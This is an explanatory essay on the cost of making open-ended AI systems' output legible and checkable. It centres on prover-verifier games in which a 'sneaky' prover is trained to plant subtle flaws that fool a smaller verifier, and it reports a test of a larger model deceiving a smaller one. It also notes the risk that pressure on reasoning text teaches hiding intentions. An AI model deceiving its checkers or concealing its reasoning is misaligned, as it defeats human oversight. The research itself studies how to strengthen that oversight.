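# The cost of requiring open-ended AI systems to produce work that people can understand and learn from

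## What learnable and legible mean, and how a cost can arise

An open-ended AI system keeps producing new things with no fixed end point, such as programs, proofs, designs, game strategies or further AI agents. The idea came out of research on artificial life and biological evolution, where it had caught on by the early 1990s. It has spread through AI research since large language models made it practical to generate and judge many variations on a program or a text. Many of the people who work on these systems want others to be able to follow what the systems produce, learn from it and notice when it is wrong. This requirement may have a cost, since a system free to produce anything might do better than one limited to what its readers can follow. How much better depends a good deal on what "follow" means and on what is being compared.

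POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley built in 2019, is an example of an open-ended system. It trains a population of simulated walkers, each on its own obstacle course. It changes the terrains a little at a time to find challenges that some walkers can handle and others cannot, and it occasionally moves a walker from one terrain to another. These transfers let some walkers cross terrains that direct training on those terrains could not teach them to cross, because they needed a skill they could only learn elsewhere. POET has no target terrain and keeps producing new pairs of terrain and walker. Each pair is an *artifact*, the usual word for a single product of an open-ended system.

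### Novelty, learnability and the observer

"Keeps producing new things" is too loose to reason with, because a random number generator does that as well. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tightened it by bringing in an *observer*, a person or a model who watches the artifacts arrive and tries to predict the later ones. At time $t$ the observer has seen the artifacts up to $X_t$ and uses them to predict some later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad the prediction turns out to be. A system shows novelty for this observer when

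$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze what the observer knows today, in other words, and pick any future artifact: a still less predictable one comes after it. The system is learnable when

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that seeing more of the earlier artifacts always makes a given later one easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if both conditions hold. POET passes for a human observer, at least for a while. Random changes to the terrains supply the novelty, and because each change is small, a terrain's ancestry is a good guide to what it looks like now. It stops passing once the walkers can cross every terrain that the program is able to describe.

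A television example shows why novelty and learnability are both needed. If each pixel on the screen takes one of 256 shades at random, a viewer soon learns that all shades are equally likely. From then on, the best possible prediction leaves 8 bits of surprise per pixel on every frame. The display is learnable, but it stops being novel because later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Now suppose that somebody switches channels at intervals, and each channel has its own arbitrary random pattern. Every switch may bring something new, but the display is not learnable because having seen more channels does not help the viewer predict the next one.

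Hughes and colleagues also imagine a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended only for a student of aerospace engineering, who is surprised by the designs and can learn from them. A mouse finds the designs novel but cannot grasp the principles behind them. A superintelligent alien who already knows all about flight can analyse the designs but finds nothing new in them.

The loss function specifies what the observer cares about. For a research student following a rival lab's papers, the loss might count only the method and ignore details such as the font. The observer must fix the loss before seeing the system, because otherwise anyone could judge any system open-ended by disregarding its output and imagining something better. Hughes and colleagues admit that their learnability condition is strict, since one confusing artifact is enough to violate it. They suggest a looser version in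 which the loss only has to become unlikely to rise as the history grows.

If the aircraft system goes on improving after the last engineer can no longer follow it, then by definition it stops being open-ended for engineers, just as it never was for the mouse. Hughes and colleagues accept this and give an example from the board game Go: at some point in its training, the program AlphaZero stops being learnable for an average player, because the player can no longer work out how to improve by studying such strange play. Under this definition, requiring products to stay learnable for people has no cost, because a system that fails the requirement is no longer open-ended for people. Identifying a cost requires either a measure from outside the definition, such as fuel burned per passenger or games won, or a more capable observer for whom the system is still open-ended after the engineers can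 no longer follow it.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise the related objection that an agent can produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. Suppose there are ten options, each with a fixed payoff somewhere between 0 and 1. Trying one option reveals a number with infinitely many decimal places, which is formally an infinite amount of information. But identifying the best option takes at most $\log 10$, about 2.3 nats or 3.3 bits, so almost everything the agent learned was useless. Zhu and Van Roy therefore count only the information required to reach a given level of reward, and they call an environment open-ended if some agent can make that quantity grow in proportion to time. Their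 definition doesn't include an observer, so it can't be used to tell whether people understand what the agent does. Studying the cost of legibility requires both a measure of performance and a reader who tries to understand the work.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping a score. *TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a society of language-model agents that leave written artifacts for one another. Two experimental conditions produced novelty at higher rates but simpler texts (0.60 and 0.63 on a combined complexity scale, against 0.73 for the best condition). The extra novelty was mostly noise, and later artifacts did not build on it.

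### Learnable, legible and checkable

Learnability is a property of a sequence of artifacts, relative to someone who observes them over time. Legibility and checkability, which people often treat as the same thing, apply to single pieces of work. Work is *legible* to a given reader when it is clear enough for that reader to follow it and spot errors. Work is *checkable* when a weaker checker, such as a person or a small program, accepts it if it is correct and rejects any incorrect work, however misleading. The checker does not need to understand the work.

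Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, define checkability through two requirements on a "prover", which produces solutions, and a "verifier", which accepts or rejects them. Completeness requires the prover to give correct solutions and the verifier to accept them. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution, including those written to fool it by an adversary of the same kind as the prover. Real models meet neither requirement perfectly, so experimenters settle for high acceptance rates and resistance to a limited range of attacks. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, argue that a system can get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the rest, so their version of completeness requires only that the verifier accept every correct solution.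 This version suits a discussion of costs better because it separates correctness from checkability, which lets us ask how much of one is lost by increasing the other.

In practice, work can have one of the three properties without the others. POET's walkers, for example, are learnable but have neither of the other two. Someone who has watched two hundred of them gets better at guessing what terrain the next one can cross. But a neural network steers each walker, and nobody can find its mistakes by reading its weights. Watching the walkers, for however long, also can't rule out a fall on new terrain.

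A computer's proof that no timetable can meet all of a school's requirements is an example of work that is checkable but neither learnable nor legible. The proof might run to forty million elementary steps. A short program can check every step and will reject the proof if any is wrong. But no head teacher will ever follow it, and last year's proof doesn't help anyone guess this year's.

Legibility on its own is harder to find. An AI system might write up readings from an instrument that nobody else can reach, each time on an unrelated subject. If the prose is clear and the arithmetic is shown, a careful reader would catch a mistake in either. But the reader could not tell if the system had invented the readings, and a month of write-ups would not help them predict what the next will contain. Legible work can usually be checked, which is why the example needs an unreachable instrument. Kirchner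 and colleagues measure human legibility by how often people under time pressure correctly judge whether a solution is right, which is close to a checkability test with a person as the checker. They describe this as only one of many possible measures.

Legibility is also different from explainability, which concerns how a model arrived at an answer, right or wrong. A reader can judge a legible answer without knowing how the model produced it. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the worry about illegible work with a short sorting routine that a very capable AI might write, which is efficient and compact but very hard for a human programmer to read.

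### Why researchers want people to keep up

Hughes and colleagues also give reasons beyond the definition for keeping open-ended systems understandable to people. They argue that people who oversee and steer such a system have to understand at least part of what its new artifacts mean, which gets harder as the artifacts grow more complex. They conclude that any such system worth building "should have the ability to bring human observers along with it", for both safety and usefulness. In a domain as wide as all of mathematics or all proteins, a system can end up producing obscure theorems and useless molecules, and someone who understands the output has to redirect it. A superhuman system might also judge itself open-ended long after people had stopped following, so Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority where safety is at stake.

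They describe two routes. People could leave the system as it is and interpret its products afterwards, preferably with automated tools. Since the products keep growing in complexity, the tools would have to keep up indefinitely, and a tool that could do so would be able to explain anything. Alternatively, designers could build the requirement in, by preferring systems that are easy to explain or by making it a system's goal to teach its observers. The second route is more likely to reduce performance, because it changes what the system produces. Interpreting the products afterwards takes effort but doesn't change them.

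Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition but draw a harsher conclusion from its novelty condition. Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will always find some later artifact less predictable than the present ones. An artifact that looks acceptably safe today is therefore weak evidence about the safety of next year's artifacts, so safety has to be certified again as the system runs. On this view, learnability matters because it allows the observer's judgement to improve as the system keeps producing new artifacts.

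The remark that an unintelligible system is no longer open-ended for people is true by definition, so it is not an argument for restraint. The claim that oversight needs understanding is substantive. Checkable work weakens it somewhat, because people can rely on the timetable certificate without following a line of it. But a checker tests only what somebody thought to specify. A wing can meet every listed requirement and still have a flaw that nobody listed, and such flaws should be expected in novel artifacts. Checking can replace understanding only where people can write down in advance everything they care about, and there are fewer such cases than one would like.

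### How to measure the loss

Such a cost is usually called a "tax". Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, uses *alignment tax* for any extra cost of making an AI system behave as people intend. A performance tax is a drop in ability, where the unaligned model scores $Z$ on some task and the aligned one scores $Z' < Z$. Development taxes are researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. Time-to-deployment taxes are months of delay. The performance tax can be negative, since training a model to be helpful has sometimes raised its benchmark scores. Kirchner and colleagues applied the word "tax" to the accuracy their model lost on school maths problems when its solutions had to be easy to check. More generally, the *legibility tax* is the performance a system loses when it must produce legible work, compared with the same system without that requirement.

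Leike prefers to convert the loss into computing. If the aligned model needs $T$ per cent more computing at the time of use to climb back from $Z'$ to $Z$, the tax is $T$ per cent. A common way to spend the extra computing is best-of-$n$: draw $n$ answers and keep the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 uses twice the computing, so its tax is 100 per cent. Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10 per cent of its tasks, for which he multiplies 4 by 10 per cent and gets 40 per cent. As a reader of the post pointed out, that is a slip. The model spends one unit on 90 per cent of tasks and four units on the remaining 10 per cent:

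$$0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times 4 = 1.3,$$

which is 30 per cent more than before. In general, best-of-$n$ on a share $p$ of tasks costs an extra $p(n-1)$. Leike's first example follows this rule and his second does not.

The same loss can look quite different in the two units. Suppose a free system solves 84 problems in 100 and a legible one solves 60, a tax of 24 points. If the legible system's failures are random, so that each new attempt has an independent 60 per cent chance of success, and somebody can always pick out the right answer, then two attempts succeed with probability $1-0.4^2=0.84$. The legible system then needs twice the computing to match the free one, a tax of 100 per cent. If it instead fails on the same 40 problems every time, no amount of computing closes the gap, and the tax in Leike's unit is infinite. Unlike a figure in points, a figure in computing therefore depends on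 an assumption about why the system fails.

How large a tax is acceptable depends on how the system is used. In a market where customers switch easily, Leike thinks that even 10 per cent might be prohibitive. For AI systems that do alignment research, he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, because they do not compete for customers. If the untaxed research would cost 1 per cent of what it takes to develop the next AI system, a tax of 1,000 per cent would raise that to 11 per cent. His condition is that the tax must not grow from one generation of systems to the next. For a system that searches for new proofs or designs, the acceptable tax could be small or large, depending on whether its owner has competitors.

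### When a restriction costs something

One way to see where the tax comes from is to treat the demand for legibility as a restriction on what the system may produce. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, took this approach to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Without defining interpretability, they assumed only that someone can say whether each classifier is interpretable. The interpretable classifiers then form a subset of all those available, and the researchers asked what follows from having to choose from that subset.

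The same reasoning works for artifacts. Let $X$ be everything the system could produce, $L$ the part of it that a given observer finds legible, and $q(x)$ the quality of artifact $x$ on the outside measure. Then

$$\max_{x\in L} q(x) \;\le\; \max_{x\in X} q(x),$$

because whatever sits in $L$ also sits in $X$. (For learnability, the members of the sets are whole sequences of artifacts.) The best of a part cannot beat the best of the whole. It can equal it, though, and does so whenever one of the best artifacts happens to be legible. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, puts this in terms of the set of models that come within a small margin of the best. A restriction costs accuracy beyond the margin only if it misses that set entirely. On many prediction tasks the set is large, and its members perform about equally well while differing a lot in how readable they are, so Fazelpour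 warns against assuming in advance that interpretability must cost anything. Whether the same holds for the best known sorting routine or the best wing is a matter for evidence, case by case.

The inequality compares the best artifacts that exist, but a real system has to find its artifacts with limited data, and there a restriction can help. Dziugaite and colleagues split a learned classifier's error into two parts: the error of the best classifier in the set, and the further error from picking the wrong one because the data were few or noisy. A smaller set never reduces the first part, but it often reduces the second, since there are fewer ways to be misled. In a made-up example, the best classifier in the full set has 5 per cent error and scarce data add 15 points, for a total of 20. The best in the interpretable subset has 10 per cent error, but the data add only 3 points, so the restricted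 learner does better with a total of 13. With a hundred times as much data, the added error would fall to a tenth if it followed the standard bounds, which shrink with the square root of the sample size. The totals would then be 6.5 per cent for the full set and 10.3 for the subset, so the tax would go from negative to positive even though the interpretable subset had not changed.

For open-ended search, this advantage should be largest where the score is noisy, as when a design is tested in only a few simulations. It should mostly disappear where an exact checker determines whether the result is correct, since a proof can't pass such a check by overfitting. Restriction can still save effort there. Hughes and colleagues note that aiming for artifacts that people value narrows the search considerably.

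A readable answer may also exist but be hard to find. Consider rules over $n$ yes-or-no features that join three conditions with "or", where each condition joins features with "and". A person can read such a rule, but no fast method can find an accurate one from examples unless two classes of computational problem (RP and NP) coincide, which hardly any theorist believes. Every such rule also has an equivalent longer form. For example, "$a$ and $b$, or $c$, or $d$" is equivalent to "$a$ or $c$ or $d$, and also $b$ or $c$ or $d$". With 100 features, the longer form has eight million possible three-way clauses, and a fast algorithm can learn which of them to keep, given more examples, but the result is unreadable. Requiring a readable rule therefore adds computing time, even though an equally accurate readable rule exists.

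Setting the best possible artifacts beside what real systems achieve splits the tax in two. Write $q^*$ for the best quality in $X$ and $q^*_L$ for the best in $L$, and let $q_{\text{free}}$ and $q_{\text{leg}}$ be what the free system and the legible system actually reach. (A system with no end point may have no best artifact, so one has to fix a date or a budget first.) Then

$$q_{\text{free}}-q_{\text{leg}} = \underbrace{(q^*-q^*_L)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\big[(q^*_L-q_{\text{leg}})-(q^*-q_{\text{free}})\big]}_{\text{avoidable}}.$$

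The *unavoidable cost* arises because no equally good legible artifact exists for that observer. The *avoidable cost* comes from how people trained the system or ran the search, and a better method could remove it. The cost from hard-to-learn rules is avoidable in this sense, although the better method may need an impossible amount of computing. The avoidable cost can be negative, as in the example with scarce data, and it can then offset an unavoidable cost so that the measured tax is zero.

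A single measurement of the tax gives only the sum of its parts. The practical way to separate them is to improve the method and see whether the gap closes. Kim and Lee closed one gap by having a second model rewrite the first model's finished solutions in checkable form, which kept accuracy at 56.9 per cent, against the original 57.0. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a smaller case, in language models trained so that their internal units act as clear on-or-off detectors. Too much pressure in training turned units into constants, which were crisp but carried no information. A rule that forced each unit's output to vary restored both legibility and quality, though this was shown only in single training runs of models with 125 million parameters. A gap that stays open supports a weaker inference, because the right method may not have been found yet.

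Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a similar split for safety training by assuming that a model stores safety and each of its abilities as directions in a $d$-dimensional space. Where two directions overlap because of the nature of the data, the tax is irreducible. Where they overlap only because the model has too little room, the tax shrinks roughly as $1/d$, provided the number of abilities grows more slowly than the model. Young suggests plotting the tax against model size to see whether it levels off. The result is mathematical, rests on a strong assumption, and has not yet been tested by experiment. It concerns safety, but the same plot would be just as informative for legibility.

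The parallel is imperfect because Young's irreducible part depends only on the data, whereas the set $L$ depends on who is reading and what they have already learned. As people learn, artifacts that were once beyond them enter $L$, and a cost that was unavoidable for earlier readers may disappear for later ones. Hughes and colleagues describe a research student who starts out knowing only Newtonian mechanics and finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics more surprising still. A physics degree usually enables such a student to understand both. The demand for legibility puts a *limit on pace* when a discovery enters $L$ late, and a *limit on reach* when it never enters, perhaps because no human memory could hold what is needed to follow it.

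## Grade-school maths solutions trained to be easy to check

The first measurement of a legibility tax came from word problems for schoolchildren. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 questions about things like ages and prices, and had ChatGPT write more like them. The arithmetic is easy, and the harder part is deciding which quantities matter and how they depend on each other. A program can instantly compare a final answer with the known one, but a person has to read the working to know whether it is sound.

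The starting model was from the GPT-4 family and had light extra training on mathematical text, including derivations by people. It wrote clear solutions but got many of the answers wrong.

### Rewarding only the right answer

The researchers first trained this model only for correctness. A grading program marked each final answer right or wrong, and reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely) used those marks as the reward. Accuracy rose substantially, but the solutions grew longer because the model began solving each question in several different ways. Late in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. At about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped suddenly as the solutions reached the maximum length. Apart from a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the reward depended only on the final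 answer, so there was little to keep the working readable.

To test how this training affected readers, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to mark solutions as right or wrong, with a strict limit of 45 seconds for each. The contractors had no scratch paper or calculator and were told to judge the proposed solution rather than solve the problem themselves. Each saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of training, so guessing would score about half. They worked for at most four hours and never learned whether their judgements were right. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. The contractors made 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person.

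The contractors could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's solutions. On solutions from the model trained for correctness, they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their performance declined most on problems the model itself could not solve reliably, where checking is most needed.

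These human results leave out the problems that were easiest and hardest for the model, about a third of the total at each stage. The model's 128 attempts at each of these were either all correct or all incorrect, so the researchers had no pair of correct and incorrect solutions to show people.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

As a remedy, they tried a game adapted from one that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prompt determines whether the prover is *helpful* or *sneaky*. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky prover should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, and it is prompted to include a subtle flaw and not point it out. The small verifier stands in for a human reader, in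 the hope that a hurried person can also check whatever a weak model can.

The link to completeness (the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions) and soundness (it rejects all incorrect ones) runs through the reward. Let $v$ be the verifier's score for a solution. Let $q=1$ if the solution suits the prover's role, meaning a correct one from the helpful prover or an incorrect one from the sneaky prover, and $q=0$ otherwise. The reward $r(v,q)$ has to meet two conditions:

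$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0)\ \text{ for all } v_1,v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1)\ \text{ whenever } v_1>v_2 .$$

A prover is rewarded more for any solution that suits its role than for any that doesn't, and among those that do, more for the more convincing one. The verifier commits to a scoring method first, and the provers then choose their best responses. If the verifier accepted even one incorrect solution, the sneaky prover would use it, so a verifier that anticipates this accepts none. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a prover are at an equilibrium of this game exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. The proof assumes that the prover can implement any function from problems to solutions, which no language model can, and there is no guarantee that training will find the equilibrium. *Neural Interactive Proofs*, a later paper on this family of games, also identifies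 important theoretical limitations in the protocol of Anil and colleagues.

In practice the training ran in rounds, with half of the problems set aside for the verifier and half for the prover:

1. A fresh copy of the small model learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. In the first round these solutions all come from the starting prover, whose mistakes are accidental. In later rounds some of them come from the provers of earlier rounds.
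2. A fresh copy of the large model writes solutions in both roles, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to the new verifier's scores.
3. The round stops once the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
4. The new solutions join the pool of training data for the next verifier. Only the pool carries over from round to round, since both models go back to their starting weights.

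One of OpenAI's published examples asks for the age of Shawna's father. He is five times as old as Shawna, and she is three times as old as Aliya, who is three. The answer is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover followed the right steps but wrote that five times nine is 36. By round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then multiplied the result by five to get 75. The second error is a little harder to notice because the arithmetic is correct.

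The reward that worked best was an odd one. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's own score to get $V'$. Then

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the first and third are correct. The average score is 0.5. The first solution earns 1.5, and the second, which is convincing but wrong, loses 0.5. The third and fourth each lose 1 because they scored below average. A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier can therefore get a lower reward than a wrong one that succeeds, which breaks the first condition of the theorem. Kirchner and colleagues did this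 on purpose, to put convincingness ahead of correctness, and it could be one cause of lost accuracy.

They also tried a reward that follows the order in the theorem, with a fixed penalty for any solution that does not suit its role. Training went worse, probably because the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could do well by recognising the style without learning anything about correctness. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to guess which prover had written a solution. With the other reward, the classifier could separate the two provers almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did no better than chance in the last round. With the ordered reward, the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout. Putting correctness first might have reduced the tax, but it seems to have made the verifier worse, and nobody showed the resulting solutions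 to human readers.

### How big the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues compared the sizes of the prover and verifier by the computing used to pretrain them. Their main verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing. Training behaved similarly for verifiers with up to about a sixtieth, but broke down outside that range.

With a verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable, and the prover ended up solving problems poorly and writing unreadable solutions. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with many sentences promising to define useful notation, then counts dollars and concludes that he paid a total of 385. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but explained them poorly, and the verifier did not get harder to fool from one round to the next. One guess is that a very weak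 verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and another is that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. The researchers had tuned the mix of training data only for the verifier a thousand times smaller than the prover, and they say poor settings could explain some of the failures.

If the lower limit is real, it matters for open-ended systems, because they get larger while people's capacity to check work grows slowly, if at all. A checker that starts at a thousandth of the system's size would drift towards a ten-thousandth. The experiment cannot settle whether hurried human readers would face the same limit, because the verifier's size is measured in computing, and people can't be placed on that scale.

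The verifiers between the two extremes became more robust. Kirchner and colleagues attacked each one with new sneaky provers, trained separately under three different rewards. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three attacks still succeeded against verifiers a thousandth of its size until round 4. Three kinds of attack are a limited test of robustness.

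*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested harder material. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions before the smaller Haiku 4.5, which was not told that Sonnet was trying to deceive it. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1 per cent). The count rose to 18 (9.1 per cent) when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. These rates are encouraging for a verifier with no special training, but the deceiver had none either. The sneaky provers in the school-maths game, by contrast, were trained against their verifier for thousands of steps. The rates are therefore better read as a lower bound on how often a determined deceiver would succeed.

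### The price in accuracy, and the evidence from readers

Over the rounds the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end they judged its solutions as well as the starting model's. The prover was by then much more accurate than the starting model, but still well short of the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee put accuracy at 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness, a legibility tax of 20 points. OpenAI describes the same result as the helpful prover achieving half of the performance gain from training only for correctness, which would place the starting model near 40 per cent.

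The tax is harder to express as extra computing, because the simple conversion assumes independent attempts and a perfect judge of the answers. The attempts are far from independent, since on a third of the problems all 128 came out the same way. The game's verifiers are fairly good judges, but not perfect. Given equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to choose from, the verifiers of later rounds more often gave the highest score to a right one. Generating several solutions and keeping the one the verifier scores highest would probably recover some of the 20 points, but nobody has measured how many.

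The human evidence is weaker for sneaky solutions than for helpful ones. The main campaign, with 75 contractors, covers the helpful prover and the model trained for correctness. The abstract's claim that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch rests on an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the solutions in order over a month, starting with round 0, and Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed because they may have learned or tired along the way. The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell with each round, and fatigue alone could produce that pattern. GPT-4's piece-by-piece grading gives the claim some independent support. The worst piece of a sneaky solution stayed very bad in every round while the average piece improved, so the flaws were becoming concentrated in one place.

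The same pilot produced the human judgments of the prover trained against an equal-sized verifier. It also tested a simpler scheme without roles, which rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. Under this scheme the verifiers became somewhat more robust, but the contractors judged solutions from later rounds no more accurately than those from earlier ones. Without this comparison, it would be hard to say how much of the gain in readability comes from the helpful and sneaky roles and how much from having any verifier at all.

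Several features of the method might have reduced accuracy without being essential to readable work. As the worked example showed, a convincing error can earn a higher reward than a correct solution that fails to convince. The helpful and sneaky provers are also one network with two prompts, so the model learns to be right and wrong at the same time, and the helpful prover's accuracy slipped towards the end of each round. The comparison depends on when the correctness-only training stopped. The researchers could have stopped it earlier, when the model was less accurate and easier to read, but they knew of no principled way to choose that point.

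Kirchner and colleagues put most weight on another cause. A language model uses its written working to reach its answer, and pressure to make that text readable for someone checking it may interfere with the model's reasoning. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the reasoning into a proof. They also warned that their figure might be too pessimistic. Splitting the work could also be safer, because pressure on the text in which a model reasons could teach it to hide its intentions there.

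### One model to solve, another to explain

Kim and Lee built such a pair in 2026. They train a *solver* only for correct answers and then keep it fixed. A *translator* receives the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the working so that a small verifier can check it. The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, whether it is right or wrong. The sneaky translator must argue for a wrong answer, and the researchers give it the right one so that it doesn't have to work out which answer to avoid. Their theorem replaces the requirement that the prover always be correct with the requirement that the translator always keep the solver's answer. An equilibrium of the new game exists exactly when the translator meets this requirement and completeness and soundness hold.

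The researchers used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with seven billion parameters, as the solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters, as the verifier. They trained on 16,000 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K and used a test set of 1,024. For comparison, they also trained a single prover in the older way.

| Experiment | Starting model | Trained only for correctness | Trained to be checkable | Share of the gain kept |
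|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | about 40% (implied) | about 80% | about 60% | half |
| Kim and Lee, older method | 9.6% | 57.0% | 22.3% | 27% |
| Kim and Lee, solver and translator | 9.6% | 57.0% | 56.9% | nearly all |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8 per cent of the test problems. The difference between 57.0 and 56.9 per cent accuracy is one problem out of 1,024, so the tax on accuracy had disappeared.

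Part of the tax shifts to computing, because the translator has to be trained and every problem now needs a translation as well as a solution. If the two were equally long, the tax would be around 100 per cent by the measure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The translations got shorter over the rounds, so the true figure is likely to be lower. For most purposes, the extra computing is better than losing one answer in four.

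Independent evidence also favours separating solving from explaining. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati trained four small models on several kinds of worked reasoning and had 100 people rate how understandable each kind was. Training on DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning gave the best accuracy in three of the four models, but people rated that reasoning the least understandable. They rated short summaries of it much higher, and the researchers recommend writing separate explanations for users.

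### What the translator has to preserve

Accuracy is a weak test of a translator, because a translation can keep the solver's final answer without preserving its argument. Kim and Lee give the faithful translator that answer and instruct it to end with that number, so its score of 99.8 per cent mostly shows that it followed this instruction.

One of Kim and Lee's examples shows how a step of the argument can go missing. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver works out that today's figure is 126, adds 42 and gets 168. Before training, the faithful translator keeps all of these steps, though wordily. After eight rounds, its solution gives the two daily figures and then the answer, 168, without the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round gives the same two figures but ends with 126. A reader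 can only choose between the two answers by finishing the problem. Kim and Lee present the shorter translation as an improvement because it gets to the point. The missing step hardly matters in a problem this small, but a missing step in a long argument could be the one with the mistake.

This is a single example, and other translations may be better. Still, there is good reason to expect some right answers to come with invalid working when training focuses mainly on the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small language models on artificial school-maths problems for which a program can determine which quantities each step should use. The models saw only valid working in training. On problems of a difficulty seen in training, a right answer almost always came with valid working. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in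 training, 31.6 per cent of the right answers came with invalid working. More than half of those cases passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. For instance, a step might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands and still come out right because both happen to be 21, an error that a contractor with 45 seconds would have trouble spotting.

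The same researchers trained another model on working in which they had shuffled a tenth of the words within each sentence. It answered 99.9 per cent of familiar problems correctly, but none of its solutions passed the check. So a model can learn to give right answers alongside working that makes no sense, and a test of accuracy would not reveal this. Artificial problems of this kind would test a translator better than GSM8K, because a program could count the translations in which every step follows.

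The translator's incentives are also awkward when the solver is wrong, which happened on 43 per cent of the test problems. The faithful translator must then present a wrong answer, and Kim and Lee adjusted its reward so that it loses points for scoring above average with the verifier. But it loses a flat 2 points for scoring below average, and with four attempts per problem, it can lose at most about 1.7 for scoring above. By that arithmetic, it still gets a better reward for making a wrong answer look slightly more convincing than the other attempts. The verifier also trains against these translations, which may make up for this.

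Kim and Lee acknowledge that they ran no test with human readers, so the claim that the translations are more legible rests on sample texts. In the school-maths game, it was the contractors who connected the verifier's scores to legibility. Kim and Lee's verifier also has about a fifth as many parameters as their translator. Parameter count and pretraining compute are different measures, but this ratio is probably much closer to the equal-sized pair that failed at OpenAI than to the ratio of one to a thousand that worked. A preliminary run with a verifier a third of the translator's size gave little visible improvement in legibility.

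There are also doubts about the comparison with the older method. The single prover kept 27 per cent of the possible gain, against half at OpenAI, which suggests a weak replication. The replication used different models, prompts, training algorithm and verifier objective, and training stopped at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. The single prover also had no private space to reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee name as another possible main cause of the loss. If they are right, a single model with a scratchpad that no verifier reads might do as well as the pair. That would still support separating reasoning from explanation, but would leave open whether explanation needs a separate model.

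### Problems that already have a readable solution

Every GSM8K problem comes with a short solution in ordinary language, so the whole 20-point loss must have been avoidable. Kim and Lee's result fits that, but it gives little reason to expect that a translator could avoid the loss for a new proof or design, which may have no short readable version.

Even here the translator started from easy material. The original training for correctness alone had produced solutions that nobody could follow, but the trained solver's solution in the library example is clear, arguably clearer than the translation produced eight rounds later. If that example is typical, the translator never had to interpret an obscure solution. Turning a long and strange argument into a readable one might take as much ability as finding it, and a translator without that ability could still copy the final answer.

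The solutions had to be understandable one at a time, to contractors with 45 seconds in the first experiment and only to a small verifier in the second. This requirement lowered accuracy by about 20 points in the first. A better method reduced the loss to about a tenth of a point in the second, but it also needed computing for a second model, and the evidence that its solutions were readable was weaker. Neither experiment gave people a chance to reduce the loss by learning to understand the solutions better. Kirchner and colleagues capped each contractor's hours partly to prevent learning on the job, and a reader who had spent a month with the strange solutions of the model trained only for correctness might have judged them differently.

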